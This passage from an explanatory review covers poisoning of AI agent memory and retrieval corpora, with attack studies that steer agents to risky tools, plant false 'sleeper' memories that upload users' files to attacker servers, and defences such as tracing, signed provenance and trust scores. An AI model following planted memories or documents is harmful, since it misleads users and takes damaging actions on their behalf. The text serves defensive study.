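An early paper, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), showed that poisoned records in a memory or knowledge base could control three real-world agents. The attacker optimises a trigger phrase that moves any query containing it into a small, separate region of the embedding space, where the poisoned records are the closest match. The attacker does not need to train the agent's model. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) later tested a version that makes a RAG system refuse to answer. With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded 89% to 93% of the time on five question sets.

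The original attack needs write access to the store and a trigger in the user's request. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) needs no trigger. In its tests, agents had to choose between a safe tool and a risky but legitimate one, for example between inspecting a faulty server's logs and shutting the server down. The attacker added three records to the 300 ordinary ones in the agent's memory. One resembled a technical fact, one an incident report and one a company policy. Together they made the risky tool look like the sensible choice, though none ordered the agent to use it.

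Across ten models and three test sets, agents chose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, and all ten models are now old. Attacks worked better when they combined different kinds of record. On one test set, using one record of each kind succeeded 78.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for three records of the same kind, although the agent also retrieved the same-kind records less often.

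The attack weakened as the agent kept working and saving notes, but it still succeeded 43.1% of the time when memory held 2,000 ordinary records. A separate language model that checked the memory for suspicious entries reduced the success rate from 78.6% to 54.9%. When the attacker delivered the poisoned records through ordinary conversation, the memory software rewrote them before storing them, but this lowered the success rate by an average of only 9.9%. All these tests covered a single choice of tool, so they did not measure how often a later step or a human reviewer would have caught the mistake.

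### A stored preference that changes the tools

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, assume an attacker who can't access the memory store directly and can only interact with the agent. The attacker gets the agent to save a preference, such as always using a certain tool. The researchers call this a memory control-flow attack, where control flow means the sequence of tools an agent uses. They count the attack as successful only if the stored preference later changes how the agent does an ordinary task. In most tests, they cleared the conversation before that task, so that only memory could carry the attack forward.

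The tests used 36 tools from each of two popular agent frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Each tool had a safe and a risky version. With poisoned memory, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the risky version in 97.2% to 100% of tests. Attacks that changed the order of steps succeeded less often, in 52.8% to 69.4% of tests. In the valve purchase, such an attack could make the workflow pay before it checks the certificate. Neither the risky tool choice nor the reordering occurred when memory was empty or held only harmless entries.

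The success rates are high partly because an agent is supposed to follow its user's preferences, which are stored in memory. The system prompt in the main tests also included an instruction to put those preferences ahead of the agent's default guidelines, but success rates were still at least 94.4% without it. The model cannot detect from the entry alone that the user never expressed the preference.

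Many memory systems summarise a conversation before storing it, and the summary may omit the attacker's text. When Xu and colleagues added this step, it kept more than a third of the malicious preferences out of memory, but every one that was stored changed the agent's choice of tool.

They also tried keeping system rules and user preferences in separate stores, with an instruction that rules always override preferences. On LangChain, the attack's success rate fell to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini and 2.8% for Claude, but only to 63.9% for Gemini. On LlamaIndex, it was 5.6% for GPT-5 mini, 58.3% for Claude and still 100% for Gemini. Most failures occurred when a model had both the rule and the preference in its context and treated a strongly worded preference as a rule.

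### Sleeper memories planted through a document

The attacker most like the one in the valve example can only plant a document. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that read such a document for a user and save a false memory about that user. The memory does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant. The false memory might be that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, or wants exported files uploaded to a server that the attacker controls.

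The attack has to pass three stages:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{written})\times P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{written})\times P(\text{used}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

To measure the first stage, the researchers created 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. The documents included news articles, legal filings, code and patents. The false memory was meant to change what the assistant says or recommends in 500 pairs, and what it does in the other 200. The attacker used the same passage for every pair, with a different false memory inserted each time.

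They tested the later stages separately, with 400 planted memories per model, because some models wrote too few false memories to give reliable results. In the table, "written" applies to assistants that manage their own memory, and "used" counts only conversations on a related subject in which the system had retrieved the memory.

| Model | Behaviour: written | Behaviour: used | Actions: written | Actions: used |
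|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

In the paper, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory 99.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap is much wider for memories about actions, at 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 6.5% for Sonnet. These rates measure how often the assistant saved the memory, not how often the attacker controlled later conversations. Sonnet's main advantage was that it saved fewer false memories, since those it did retrieve were more likely to change its behaviour than they were for GPT-5.5.

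For related requests, every model's retrieval rate was between 90% and 98%. Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives GPT-5.5 an overall rate of roughly 50% for behaviour and 69% for actions, compared with roughly 40% and 4% for Sonnet. Pulipaka and colleagues' own combined rates for the six models ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% for behaviour and from 3.0% to 66.0% for actions, so the 69% estimate is a little too high. For unrelated requests, the combined rate never exceeded 5%.

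The writing rates also depend on the product around the model. When a separate program managed the memory, GPT-5.5's rate for behaviour fell to 75.0% and Sonnet's to 13.6%. GPT-5.5's rate also dropped when the researchers gave it the document layout and memory tools of a Claude or Gemini assistant. They then chose 25 attacks that had already succeeded and tried them on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. Because the attacks were selected this way, the result isn't an estimate of Claude's general failure rate.

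Instructions not to form memories from outside content helped, though unevenly. With optimised wording, the writing rate for behaviour fell to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.2% for Kimi. Against an attacker who had adapted to the instructions, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%.

### Tracing a wrong answer to the texts behind it

Telling an agent that it has made a mistake doesn't repair its memory, so someone has to find the poisoned text and remove it. When Xu and colleagues corrected their agents in conversation, the agents went back to using the attacker's tool in every test once a later task retrieved the stored preference.

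RAGOrigin, the tracing method in *Who Taught the Lie?*, starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It ranks the whole corpus by similarity to the question and tests the texts in batches, usually of five. The model answers the question from each batch alone, and a second model checks whether the answer matches the wrong one. RAGOrigin stops when exactly half of the batches tested so far have reproduced the wrong answer. For example, if the first two batches of five reproduce it and the next two don't, RAGOrigin stops with 20 candidates. It searches past the original top five because a poisoned text in sixth place would move up if someone deleted one above it.

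RAGOrigin then gives each candidate *u* three scores. ES is its similarity to the question. SC measures how well a small language model predicts the question after reading the candidate, and GC how well it predicts the wrong answer. After converting the scores to a common scale, marked by the bars, RAGOrigin averages them:

$$RS(u)=\frac{\overline{ES}(u)+\overline{SC}(u)+\overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

A clustering algorithm splits the candidates into two groups by this average and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. Nobody has to choose a threshold or know how many texts the attacker planted.

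On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin's accuracy was 97% to 100% across nine attacks, and it flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts. Deleting the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rates from 69–100% to at most 1% on all five question sets. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin also remained effective against attackers who knew the method and padded their texts to lower the scores.

This assumes someone notices the wrong answer and reports it honestly. An attacker could report a correct answer as wrong to get good documents deleted, so the researchers recommend that a person check the result.

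RAGOrigin flags whole texts, which wastes useful material if the attacker has added only one sentence to a document. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces the answer to a particular passage instead. It logs every prompt and the position of each retrieved chunk. When an answer looks wrong, the system first hides the text that most obviously supports it and runs the model again. If the wrong answer persists, the system hides whole chunks one at a time to find the one that most affects the answer. It does the same with sentences and phrases inside that chunk, then repeatedly halves the most influential phrase to find the shortest text whose removal changes the answer.

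Cui and Liu compared the marked passages with the text the attacker had actually planted. They used an F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of marked characters that were poisoned, with recall *R*, the share of poisoned characters that the system marked:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Averaged over six models, the score ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. At worst, 23% of the marked text was harmless. The scores cover only runs in which the model repeated a wrong answer that appeared in a retrieved chunk, and the search relies partly on finding that answer's wording. The method looks for one or a few continuous passages, so an argument spread over several documents, as in the FORGE attack, would be harder to trace.

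### Tracing back through a workflow

In a workflow, a harmful document may take effect several steps before the mistake becomes visible. RAGOrigin's accuracy was again 97% to 100% on one multi-step design, IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning and searching. But the attackers in those tests had still written their texts for the question the user asked.

The forged amendment would be much harder to find. If the manager reported that choosing Cedar was a mistake, RAGOrigin would rank documents by their similarity to the manager's request, but the workflow found the amendment through a narrow search about delivery rules. The amendment names no supplier, so a model that reads it alone is unlikely to predict "Cedar". At least two of the amendment's three scores could therefore be low, even though it caused the error. The manager may not report a mistake at all, because the recommendation follows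 logically from what looks like company policy.

Cui and Liu's method would do better on the later order for pressure gauges. Hiding the note that stores the preference would change the choice of supplier, so the method should correctly identify the note. It wouldn't find the amendment, which isn't in that prompt. An investigator could then apply the method to the session in which the workflow wrote the note, treating the note as the output to explain.

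This requires the company to have kept full logs of old sessions and to be able to rerun steps without sending another email or payment. Errors also compound, so if each step back is right 90% of the time, three steps are all right only 73% of the time. Neither study tested a chain like this, and *Who Taught the Lie?* leaves even multi-turn conversations to future work.

Another approach is to record where text came from while the workflow is running. *LMLineage* (2026) does this for each sentence. In one agent session, it attributed 66% of a sentence to the result of a tool call and 34% to the model. In a demonstration where an agent had run a destructive command, clicking the sentence responsible led back to the poisoned part of a web page. Investigators need such links, but the demonstration doesn't show how often they are correct.

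### Removing what the document left behind

Once the company has found the amendment, deleting the file is only the start. Other copies of its content may be in use:

| What remains | Why deleting the file may not remove it |
|---|---|
| Chunks in the search index | The index may not update until its next synchronisation |
| A cached answer | The system reuses it without searching again |
| The summary of the valve order | It repeats the false rule in new words |
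| The stored preference | It may have no link to the amendment |
| The payments agent's notes | They are in another system |

*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests whether a model can still recover information from a summary after the system has deleted the source. It covers deleted information in general, not poison specifically. It also examines a remedy in which the system keeps a record of the sources used in each summary. When a source is deleted, the system withdraws every summary that drew on it and rebuilds those summaries from the remaining sources.

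Such a record of derivation can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each item to whatever the system made from it. The items to review after finding a poisoned document *d* are those that the arrows lead to, directly or through other items:

$$\mathrm{Affected}(d)=\{x: d\rightarrow\cdots\rightarrow x\}$$

The set for the amendment would include the stored preference, the valve summary and the later order for gauges. The system could rebuild the summary from the real policy and the suppliers' offers. It couldn't undo a payment, but staff could use the record to see which orders to check.

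In *AfterDeleteBench* the record is complete by design, so the results show the best this kind of deletion could achieve. Real records will have gaps. The easiest thing to log is what the system read before it wrote a note, but according to *MemShift* (2026), this only approximates what the note depends on. If the workflow read 20 documents and used one, deleting every note from that session whenever any of the 20 proved bad would destroy a lot of sound work. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) treats reliably passing deletions on to derived facts as an open question.

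The record must also identify the right source. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores which agent created each memory and a history of changes, so an administrator can isolate everything one agent wrote. This would help against a malicious agent, but in the valve example the company's own agent wrote the false preference, and isolating its work would also remove its good notes. The entry needs to point to the amendment, and an attacker must not be able to alter that link, which is one reason to sign provenance records.

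Some direct evidence suggests that recording the source of each memory entry helps with removing poison. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agent memory, compares seven ways of cleaning a poisoned store. Deleting entries from untrusted sources worked best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Scanning the content for signs of an attack scored 0.036, close to doing nothing, because the poison consisted of plausible false statements. The developers were testing their own format, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

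Deleting memories by source failed when the attacker's instruction was inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. Removing that memory would also delete the true information in it, so *memorywire* sets such memories aside for a person to review. If the workflow had saved the false 14-day rule in the same note as Alder's real delivery record, an employee would have to separate the two.

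## Provenance: checking where a document came from

A record of where text came from helps staff clean up after an attack. A system can also use it earlier, to keep a poisoned document out of the corpus. Few defences work that early. For example, all five defences that *DenialRAG* (2026) tests assume the document is already in the corpus.

### What provenance can establish

Provenance is the record of who produced a document, when, and how it reached the system. Before relying on a document, the purchasing workflow needs to check whether the named source issued it, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether its content is correct. Provenance can establish the first two, but not whether the content is correct.

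| Document | Issued by the named source? | Unchanged since? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real purchasing policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The forged 14-day amendment | No | Yes | No |
| Alder's delivery record, after someone changes 24 days to 34 | Yes | No | No |
| A page on which Cedar promises delivery in 5 days instead of 12 | Yes | Yes | No |

A perfect provenance check would catch the forged amendment and the altered record. It would pass Cedar's page, because Cedar really did write it.

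The best-known provenance standard for photographs and other media, from an industry project called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), has the same limit. The standard covers whether statements about a file belong to that file, are correctly formed and are free from tampering, but not whether they are good or bad, according to the guiding principles in C2PA's *Content Credentials*. A valid signature identifies the key that signed the statements, but a legitimate signer can still sign something misleading, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains. How far to trust the content therefore depends on how far the reader trusts the signer, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises some of the standard's advocates for overstating what it delivers.

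Checking provenance does more to validate a company rule than a factual claim. A signature cannot make a stated delivery time true, but a purchasing rule is valid because someone with authority issued it, so confirming the issuer is most of what is needed to confirm the rule. Provenance is therefore especially useful against the forged amendment, which passed every check on prices, certificates and delivery times.

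### How signed admission works

Under signed admission, a document enters the corpus only with an attestation, a signed statement that binds the document's exact content to its source and date. The issuer signs the statement with a private key, a secret number, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature.

| Step | What happens | What happens to the forged amendment |
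|---|---|---|
| Normalise | Software puts the text into a standard form, so that differences such as line endings don't matter | Nothing unusual |
| Hash | Software computes a short fingerprint of the text | It gets a fingerprint of its own |
| Sign | The issuer signs the fingerprint, source and date | The attacker can sign, but not with the purchasing director's key |
| Verify | The system checks the signature against the named issuer's public key | The check fails if the amendment names the director |
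| Assign a tier | The system looks up what this signer may issue | The attacker's own key carries no authority over policy |
| Decide | The system admits or rejects the document | The system rejects it |

With *N* for normalising, *H* for the hash function and *d* for the document, the issuer computes:

$$h=H(N(d)),\qquad \sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{private}}(h,\text{source},\text{date})$$

The system doesn't rely on the issuer's copy of the hash. It computes a new one from the document it received, *d′*, and continues only if:

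$$\mathrm{Verify}_{\mathrm{public}}\big(\sigma,\;H(N(d')),\;\text{source},\;\text{date}\big)=1$$

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit hash. Changing "30 days" to "14 days" in the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash.

A valid signature shows only who signed a document, so the system also needs the tiers. The company might accept policies only from the purchasing director, delivery records only from the warehouse manager, and product details from each supplier. The system would then accept Cedar's signature on its own price list but not on a purchasing rule.

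The signature also has to come from the document's issuer. In the valve example, a clerk saved the forged amendment from an email. If the company's software signs every file that staff save, it gives the forged amendment a genuine company signature.

A hash list, or manifest, is a simpler check that doesn't require signed documents. Staff keep a list of approved documents and their hashes, and the system accepts only files whose hashes match. Anyone who can edit the list can add any document to it, so the company has to protect the list.

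### Methods from software and media

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) explains that these ideas come from other fields. Sigstore lets software publishers sign their releases. In-toto adds an attestation for each step of a production process, so a user can check how the finished program was made. SLSA defines levels of assurance for software built this way. C2PA applies similar methods to media, using a signed manifest that describes a file's origin and edits.

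Attesting each step matters for RAG because the model reads chunks that the retriever finds through their vectors, not the original file. An intruder with access to the vector store could change a signed document's vectors without altering the document, so that searches return it for the wrong queries or not at all.

Wanger's VectorPin signs each stored vector together with a hash of the source text and the name of the embedding model. Any later change to the vector invalidates the signature, and the check can distinguish an altered vector from a mismatched text or a different model. This detection follows from the protocol's design and doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

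Few products offer such checks yet. Wanger surveyed seven vector stores, including Pinecone, Qdrant and Chroma, and found none with built-in provenance attestation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), four major AI vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, provide retrieval with source citations, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the corpus. The model generates the citations, and readers could not use them to detect tampering with the source.

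### Why a mostly signed corpus may not be mostly safe

A company will rarely get every document signed, so it needs to know how much partial coverage helps. A tempting rule is that the attack success rate (ASR) falls in line with the unsigned share. If *p* is the share of documents with a valid attestation, and ASR₀ is the success rate without a defence, the rule would be:

$$\mathrm{ASR}\le(1-p)\,\mathrm{ASR}_0$$

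With 99% of the corpus signed and an undefended success rate of 97%, the limit would be just under 1%.

An attacker who adds documents can leave them unsigned. The rule would make sense if the attacker instead had to alter one existing document chosen at random, because the change would break a signature 99 times out of 100. In a corpus of 2.7 million texts, the size of the smallest one in Zou and colleagues' tests of PoisonedRAG, signing 99% leaves 27,000 texts unsigned, and five planted ones barely change that number. An attacker may need only one planted text, which is the limit *ToxicRAG* (2026) sets for every attack it compares.

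If the system admits unsigned texts and ranks them like any others, the signatures don't affect the similarity scores. The same five texts reach the top of the results, and the attack still succeeds 97% of the time. If the system rejects all unsigned texts, the attack fails completely, whether honest publishers signed 99% of the corpus or 10%. The bound therefore doesn't follow from the share of signed documents alone.

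A sounder limit depends on what can reach the model during the task under attack. Suppose that outsiders can't sign as a trusted source or alter a signed document. Planted text can then change a decision only if unsigned text enters the context at some step, including through stored notes:

$$P(\text{decision changed by planted text})\le P(\text{unsigned text enters the context})$$

For a task that includes an ordinary web search, the right-hand side is close to 1. If the purchasing workflow takes its rules only from signed policies, unsigned text can't supply a rule, even if most of the company's other files are unsigned. The company would therefore gain more from signing all its policies, and taking rules only from those, than from signing 99% of all its files.

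### Insiders and replaced documents

That limit assumes the attacker can't obtain a trusted signature, so it doesn't cover insiders. An employee authorised to sign policies can sign a false one, and it will pass every check. Wanger acknowledges the same weakness in VectorPin, which fails if an attacker steals the private key or gets a malicious item signed when it first enters the system.

An insider can also replace an approved document instead of adding a new one. Suppose an employee opens the purchasing policy and changes 30 days to 14. A hash list will catch this if the system compares the file's hash with the one staff approved, but not if the update software calculates a new hash for whatever version it finds.

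An attacker who replaces a document also doesn't have to compete for a place in the results. Changing one number barely changes a chunk's vector, so the altered policy ranks about where the real one did, and the real one is no longer there to contradict it.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends guarding against insiders with separation of duties, approval workflows, audit logs and careful key management. In the valve example, one employee could draft a policy change and another could sign it after seeing which words differ from the last approved version. A change from 30 to 14 would be easy to spot. It could still get through if both employees were dishonest, or if one were dishonest and the other signed without reading.

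### An experiment with building rules

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested a hash list on documents from the UK government's official guidance on building regulations, where a wrong number could be dangerous. The 150 test questions covered details such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The main hypotheses and thresholds were set before the attacks were run.

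The system, LightRAG, gives its model ordinary text chunks along with short descriptions of things and the relations between them, such as a stair and its required width. The descriptions come from a graph that a language model builds while reading the documents. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the provider replaced with V4.1 before the attacks began.

For the text attack, He adapted PoisonedRAG, using passages that stated a wrong value in the style of the official guidance. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's value and none of the correct ones. With five passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions in at least two of three runs.

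That is far below PoisonedRAG's 97%, partly because this measure is stricter and partly because the correct evidence was still available to the model. Five planted passages made up about 42% of the sources that the answers cited, whereas in the PoisonedRAG experiment planted passages made up nearly all the retrieved passages. Even so, about 60% of the answers to the attacked questions lacked the correct value. When only one passage was planted, it was still cited in every run.

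He tested the defences against a different attack, which targeted the graph using passages that made false claims about where a rule applies. This attack succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions. He didn't repeat the defence tests with the text attack.

There were three defences. The retrieval filter combined a hash list with measures of how relevant and how unusual the text was. The graph check compared numbers in the graph with a table of official values. The answer check used a second model to test each sentence of an answer against its cited sources, and withheld the answer if it couldn't confirm every sentence.

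The table covers 72 attacked questions and 78 others on the same system, with three runs each. A refusal counts as a wrong answer.

| Defence | Attack success | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
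| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Retrieval filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The retrieval filter was the only defence that clearly helped. Chunks from listed documents received a provenance score of 2 and chunks from unlisted documents received −1, which pushed the planted chunks out of the model's context without any check of their content. In one run with all three defences, the search found about 55 planted chunks per attacked question, and none reached the model.

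In a separate test without an attack, the filter didn't change accuracy, though the statistical uncertainty allowed for a loss of up to 4.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the list is harmless, because every document in the test was on it, so they all received the same provenance score and the list couldn't affect their order. A variant with a different check for unusual text lost 32 points, so other parts of such a filter can reduce accuracy even if the list doesn't.

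### The excluded document that got through

He also tested what happens to a genuine document that isn't on the list, using a 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and 20 questions that depended on it.

| The amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the corpus | 3 of 20 |
| In the corpus but not on the hash list | 17 of 20 |
| In the corpus and on the hash list | 16 of 20 |

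The filter only partly excluded the unapproved amendment, though it had seemed to exclude it completely without disadvantaging the people who needed the document. The amendment had been used to build LightRAG's graph, and the filter removed only text chunks. The amendment's distinctive wording could be traced for 16 of the questions. In 14 of those, it reached the model through the graph's descriptions, and it never did so through a chunk.

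Planted text took the same route. With only the filter on, the attack still succeeded in five runs, and none of those answers cited a planted chunk. For each of two attacked questions from a later round of tests, He examined the model's full context three times and found the false claim in the graph's descriptions every time.

The descriptions had no record of the documents they were built from, so the filter had nothing to check. Stored notes and summaries can also lack this record. A system can avoid the problem by checking each document before building anything from it, as He's thesis recommends, or by attaching the source to every chunk, description and note. If either method had worked fully here, the system would presumably have answered about 3 of the 20 questions, as it did without the amendment. The test would then have shown how many answers are lost when an honest document is excluded.

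### Refusals and other reasons for a zero

With all three defences on, He's system had an attack success rate of zero. It also refused 79.6% of the attacked questions. Every answer to an attacked question falls into one of four groups, whose shares add up to 1:

$$P(\text{correct})+P(\text{attacker's answer})+P(\text{other error})+P(\text{refusal})=1$$

The attack success rate measures only how often a system gives the attacker's answer. With all three defences, the system answered 16.7% of questions correctly, gave the attacker's answer to 0%, made other errors on 3.7% and refused 79.6%. With the retrieval filter alone, it answered 85.7% correctly, gave the attacker's answer to 2.3%, made other errors on 12.0% and refused 0%. Comparing only attack success rates would therefore favour using all three defences, even though that system answers only about one question in five.

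All four combinations that included the answer check lowered the success rate by refusing between 69% and 80% of the attacked questions. In the main round of tests, the check never identified a contradiction. It refused because it couldn't confirm sentences. LightRAG's citations made that likely because they pointed to whole files, so the check had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. A better version of the check might refuse less. In a purchasing workflow, frequent refusals would also give an attacker an easy way to delay orders.

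In He's experiment, attackers who knew about the defences also scored zero against the full set. But the filter had already removed all their planted chunks, so the result hardly tested the answer check. These attackers could not change the hash list or an approved document, so the experiment doesn't measure the danger from insiders.

The measured attack success rate can be zero even when an attack works. In a small test without a defence, He planted notices of invented 2026 amendments, similar to the forged amendment in the valve example. One raised the minimum width of certain escape stairs from 800 to 900 millimetres. All 18 answers presented the false value as current. None counted as a successful attack, because each also mentioned a correct value, which it attributed to an older edition. Ten of the 18 were marked correct under the scoring rules.

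A zero is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate, the accuracy on attacked and ordinary questions, and evidence of whether planted text reached the model. Reading some of the answers also helps.

### New documents and old versions

A hash list cannot distinguish a genuine new document from a forged one until somebody approves the genuine one. The company could hold new documents in a queue, outside the index, while staff confirm them with the supposed issuer. One call to the purchasing director would be enough to check the forged amendment. While a genuine safety amendment waits in the queue, the workflow gives outdated answers, so urgent kinds of document need a faster route to approval.

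An attacker could also reuse an outdated document. If the company replaces a signed policy, the old version still has a valid signature and an unchanged hash, so an attacker could put it back in the corpus without forging anything. The system needs a record of when each version takes effect and which one replaced it, as well as who signed it.

Models don't reliably work out which rules are in force. He put 12 questions about versions and dates to larger collections of the building guidance, with no attacker involved. In each of two collections, the system said a rule was current when it wasn't yet in force in one of the five answers that He checked for this error. One of those two answers cited the booklet that introduced the rule.

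### Web pages without signatures

On the open web, the workflow can infer very little from a missing signature. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), publishers choose whether to attach C2PA credentials, and screenshots, re-encoding and most upload systems remove them. Rejecting all unsigned pages would keep out the attacker's comparison article, but also most honest reviews and probably Cedar's product page.

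Text is harder to sign than a photograph because it often has nowhere to store the signature. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* can store the signed manifest in a web page's code or in a comment or header of a structured file. For plain text, it encodes the manifest as invisible characters, which survive copying and pasting.

Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, point out that this last method breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines characters for computers. Attackers can also hide instructions in invisible characters, so a careful system may remove such characters when it normalises a document. This would remove the signature too, so the system would have to extract and check the manifest first.

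A valid signature may not cover the whole file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* notes that C2PA lets a signer exclude part of a file from the check. Changes to that part don't break the signature. An attacker can also strip a manifest and attach a new one with different claims. The workflow must therefore check who signed the file and what the signature covers.

The attacker can sign the comparison article with their own key, so signatures on web pages help most when the workflow already knows whose key to expect. Cedar's key could confirm that a price list came from Cedar. A current certificate signed by the safety body could refute the false report that Alder's certificate had lapsed, provided the workflow also checked that the body hadn't withdrawn it. The workflow has no known key for an independent reviewer it has never encountered, so it has to decide on other grounds how much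 weight to give the review.

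## Trust scores for retrieved sources

A trust score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that expresses how far a system should rely on a source or document. It allows the system to rely partly on a page of uncertain value, such as an unknown reviewer's page that might be the best evidence about a supplier or might be the attacker's work. The purchasing workflow might give the company's own policy 0.95, Cedar's product page 0.6 and the anonymous comparison article 0.3.

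### Where the scores come from

The simplest method is to give each document a fixed score based on its type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) do this in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They based the scores on their own assumptions about health information and don't claim to have found the best values.

| Type of source | Trust score |
|---|---|
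| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

*MIRAGE: Defending Long-Form RAG Against Misinformation Pollution* (2026), a defence unrelated to the attack of the same name described earlier, uses a list of web domains with weights from 0.20 to 0.90. Reputation is meant to count for less than agreement between sources, so the gap between the worst and best domains adds at most 0.35 to a claim's score, while the first independent source to support the claim adds 0.69. But each further supporter adds less, and the third adds only 0.29, so reputation can sometimes outweigh agreement.

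A system can also judge a source by its record. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, keep a score for each source based on past rulings about its documents, using a Beta distribution, a standard way to estimate a rate from a count of successes and failures. In the simplest version, a source with *g* documents found accurate and *b* found false has a trust score of:

$$t=\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

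A new source starts at 0.5, and one with 18 accurate documents and no false ones has 0.95. But someone has to find out which documents were accurate. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested a rule that adjusts trust scores after each query, but it relied on answer labels that a working system wouldn't have. The scores for AI-generated and user-generated sources never changed in that test, because the system adjusts only the source types that reach its top five results. The test therefore doesn't show that the rule can lower a bad source's score.

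A committee of experts could score the documents instead. In Liu, Che and Li's *TrustRAG* (2026), experts vote in secret when someone registers a document, and cryptographic software combines the votes into a score that anyone can verify. The design assumes that enough participants are honest. Liu and colleagues state that a high score means the committee approved the document, not that its content is true.

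The remaining option is to judge the text itself. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, calculate a Trust Index from three checks:

$$T=0.4F+0.35C+0.25(1-P)$$

*F* measures how well the retrieved documents support the answer, *C* measures how well they agree with one another, and *P* is the estimated probability of poison. A further adjustment lowers *T* when *P* is above 0.7. Giri and colleagues tested the index on several kinds of poisoned text, with about 15 samples of each. It caught every planted instruction and 53% of added contradictions, but only 20% of subtle distortions and none of the swapped names or numbers. Changing 30 days to 14 in the purchasing policy is a number swap.

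### Where the scores act

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests using trust scores when a system builds its index, ranks documents and generates its answer. A system can also use them to filter results between ranking and answering. The choice of stage affects what happens to an honest source whose score is too low.

| Where the score acts | What the system does | Effect of an unfairly low score |
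|---|---|---|
| Before ranking | Keeps low-trust documents out of the index | No search can find the document |
| During ranking | Combines trust with similarity | The document may miss the top *k* |
| After retrieval | Drops low-trust documents from the results | The model has less evidence |
| In the model's context | Adds a note about the source's reliability | The model may discount good evidence |

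A filter that acts after retrieval can't recover documents that the retriever left out. If the retriever returns only five documents and the attacker wrote all of them, removing them leaves the model with no sources. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon therefore retrieve 15 candidates, rescore them and keep the best five.

### Multiplying similarity by trust

One way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them, with an exponent α that controls how much trust matters:

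$$\mathrm{score}(q,d)=\mathrm{sim}(q,d)\times t(d)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the attacker's comparison article has a similarity of 0.90 and a trust score of 0.3, while an honest trade report has 0.60 and 0.8. The result depends on α:

| | α = 1 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's article | 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.90 × 0.3⁰·²⁵ ≈ 0.67 |
| Trade report | 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.60 × 0.8⁰·²⁵ ≈ 0.57 |

With α = 1, the trade report ranks first. With α = 0.25, the same trust scores put the attacker's article first. The order changes where the two scores are equal:

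$$\alpha^*=\frac{\ln(0.90/0.60)}{\ln(0.8/0.3)}\approx0.41$$

The right exponent also depends on the embedding model. If the model gives every plausible document a similarity between 0.70 and 0.85, a source with a trust score of 0.3 can't outrank one with a score of 0.8 unless α is below about 0.2. At α = 1, trust would determine nearly all of the ranking, and the less trusted source would rank lower even if its page answered the question far better.

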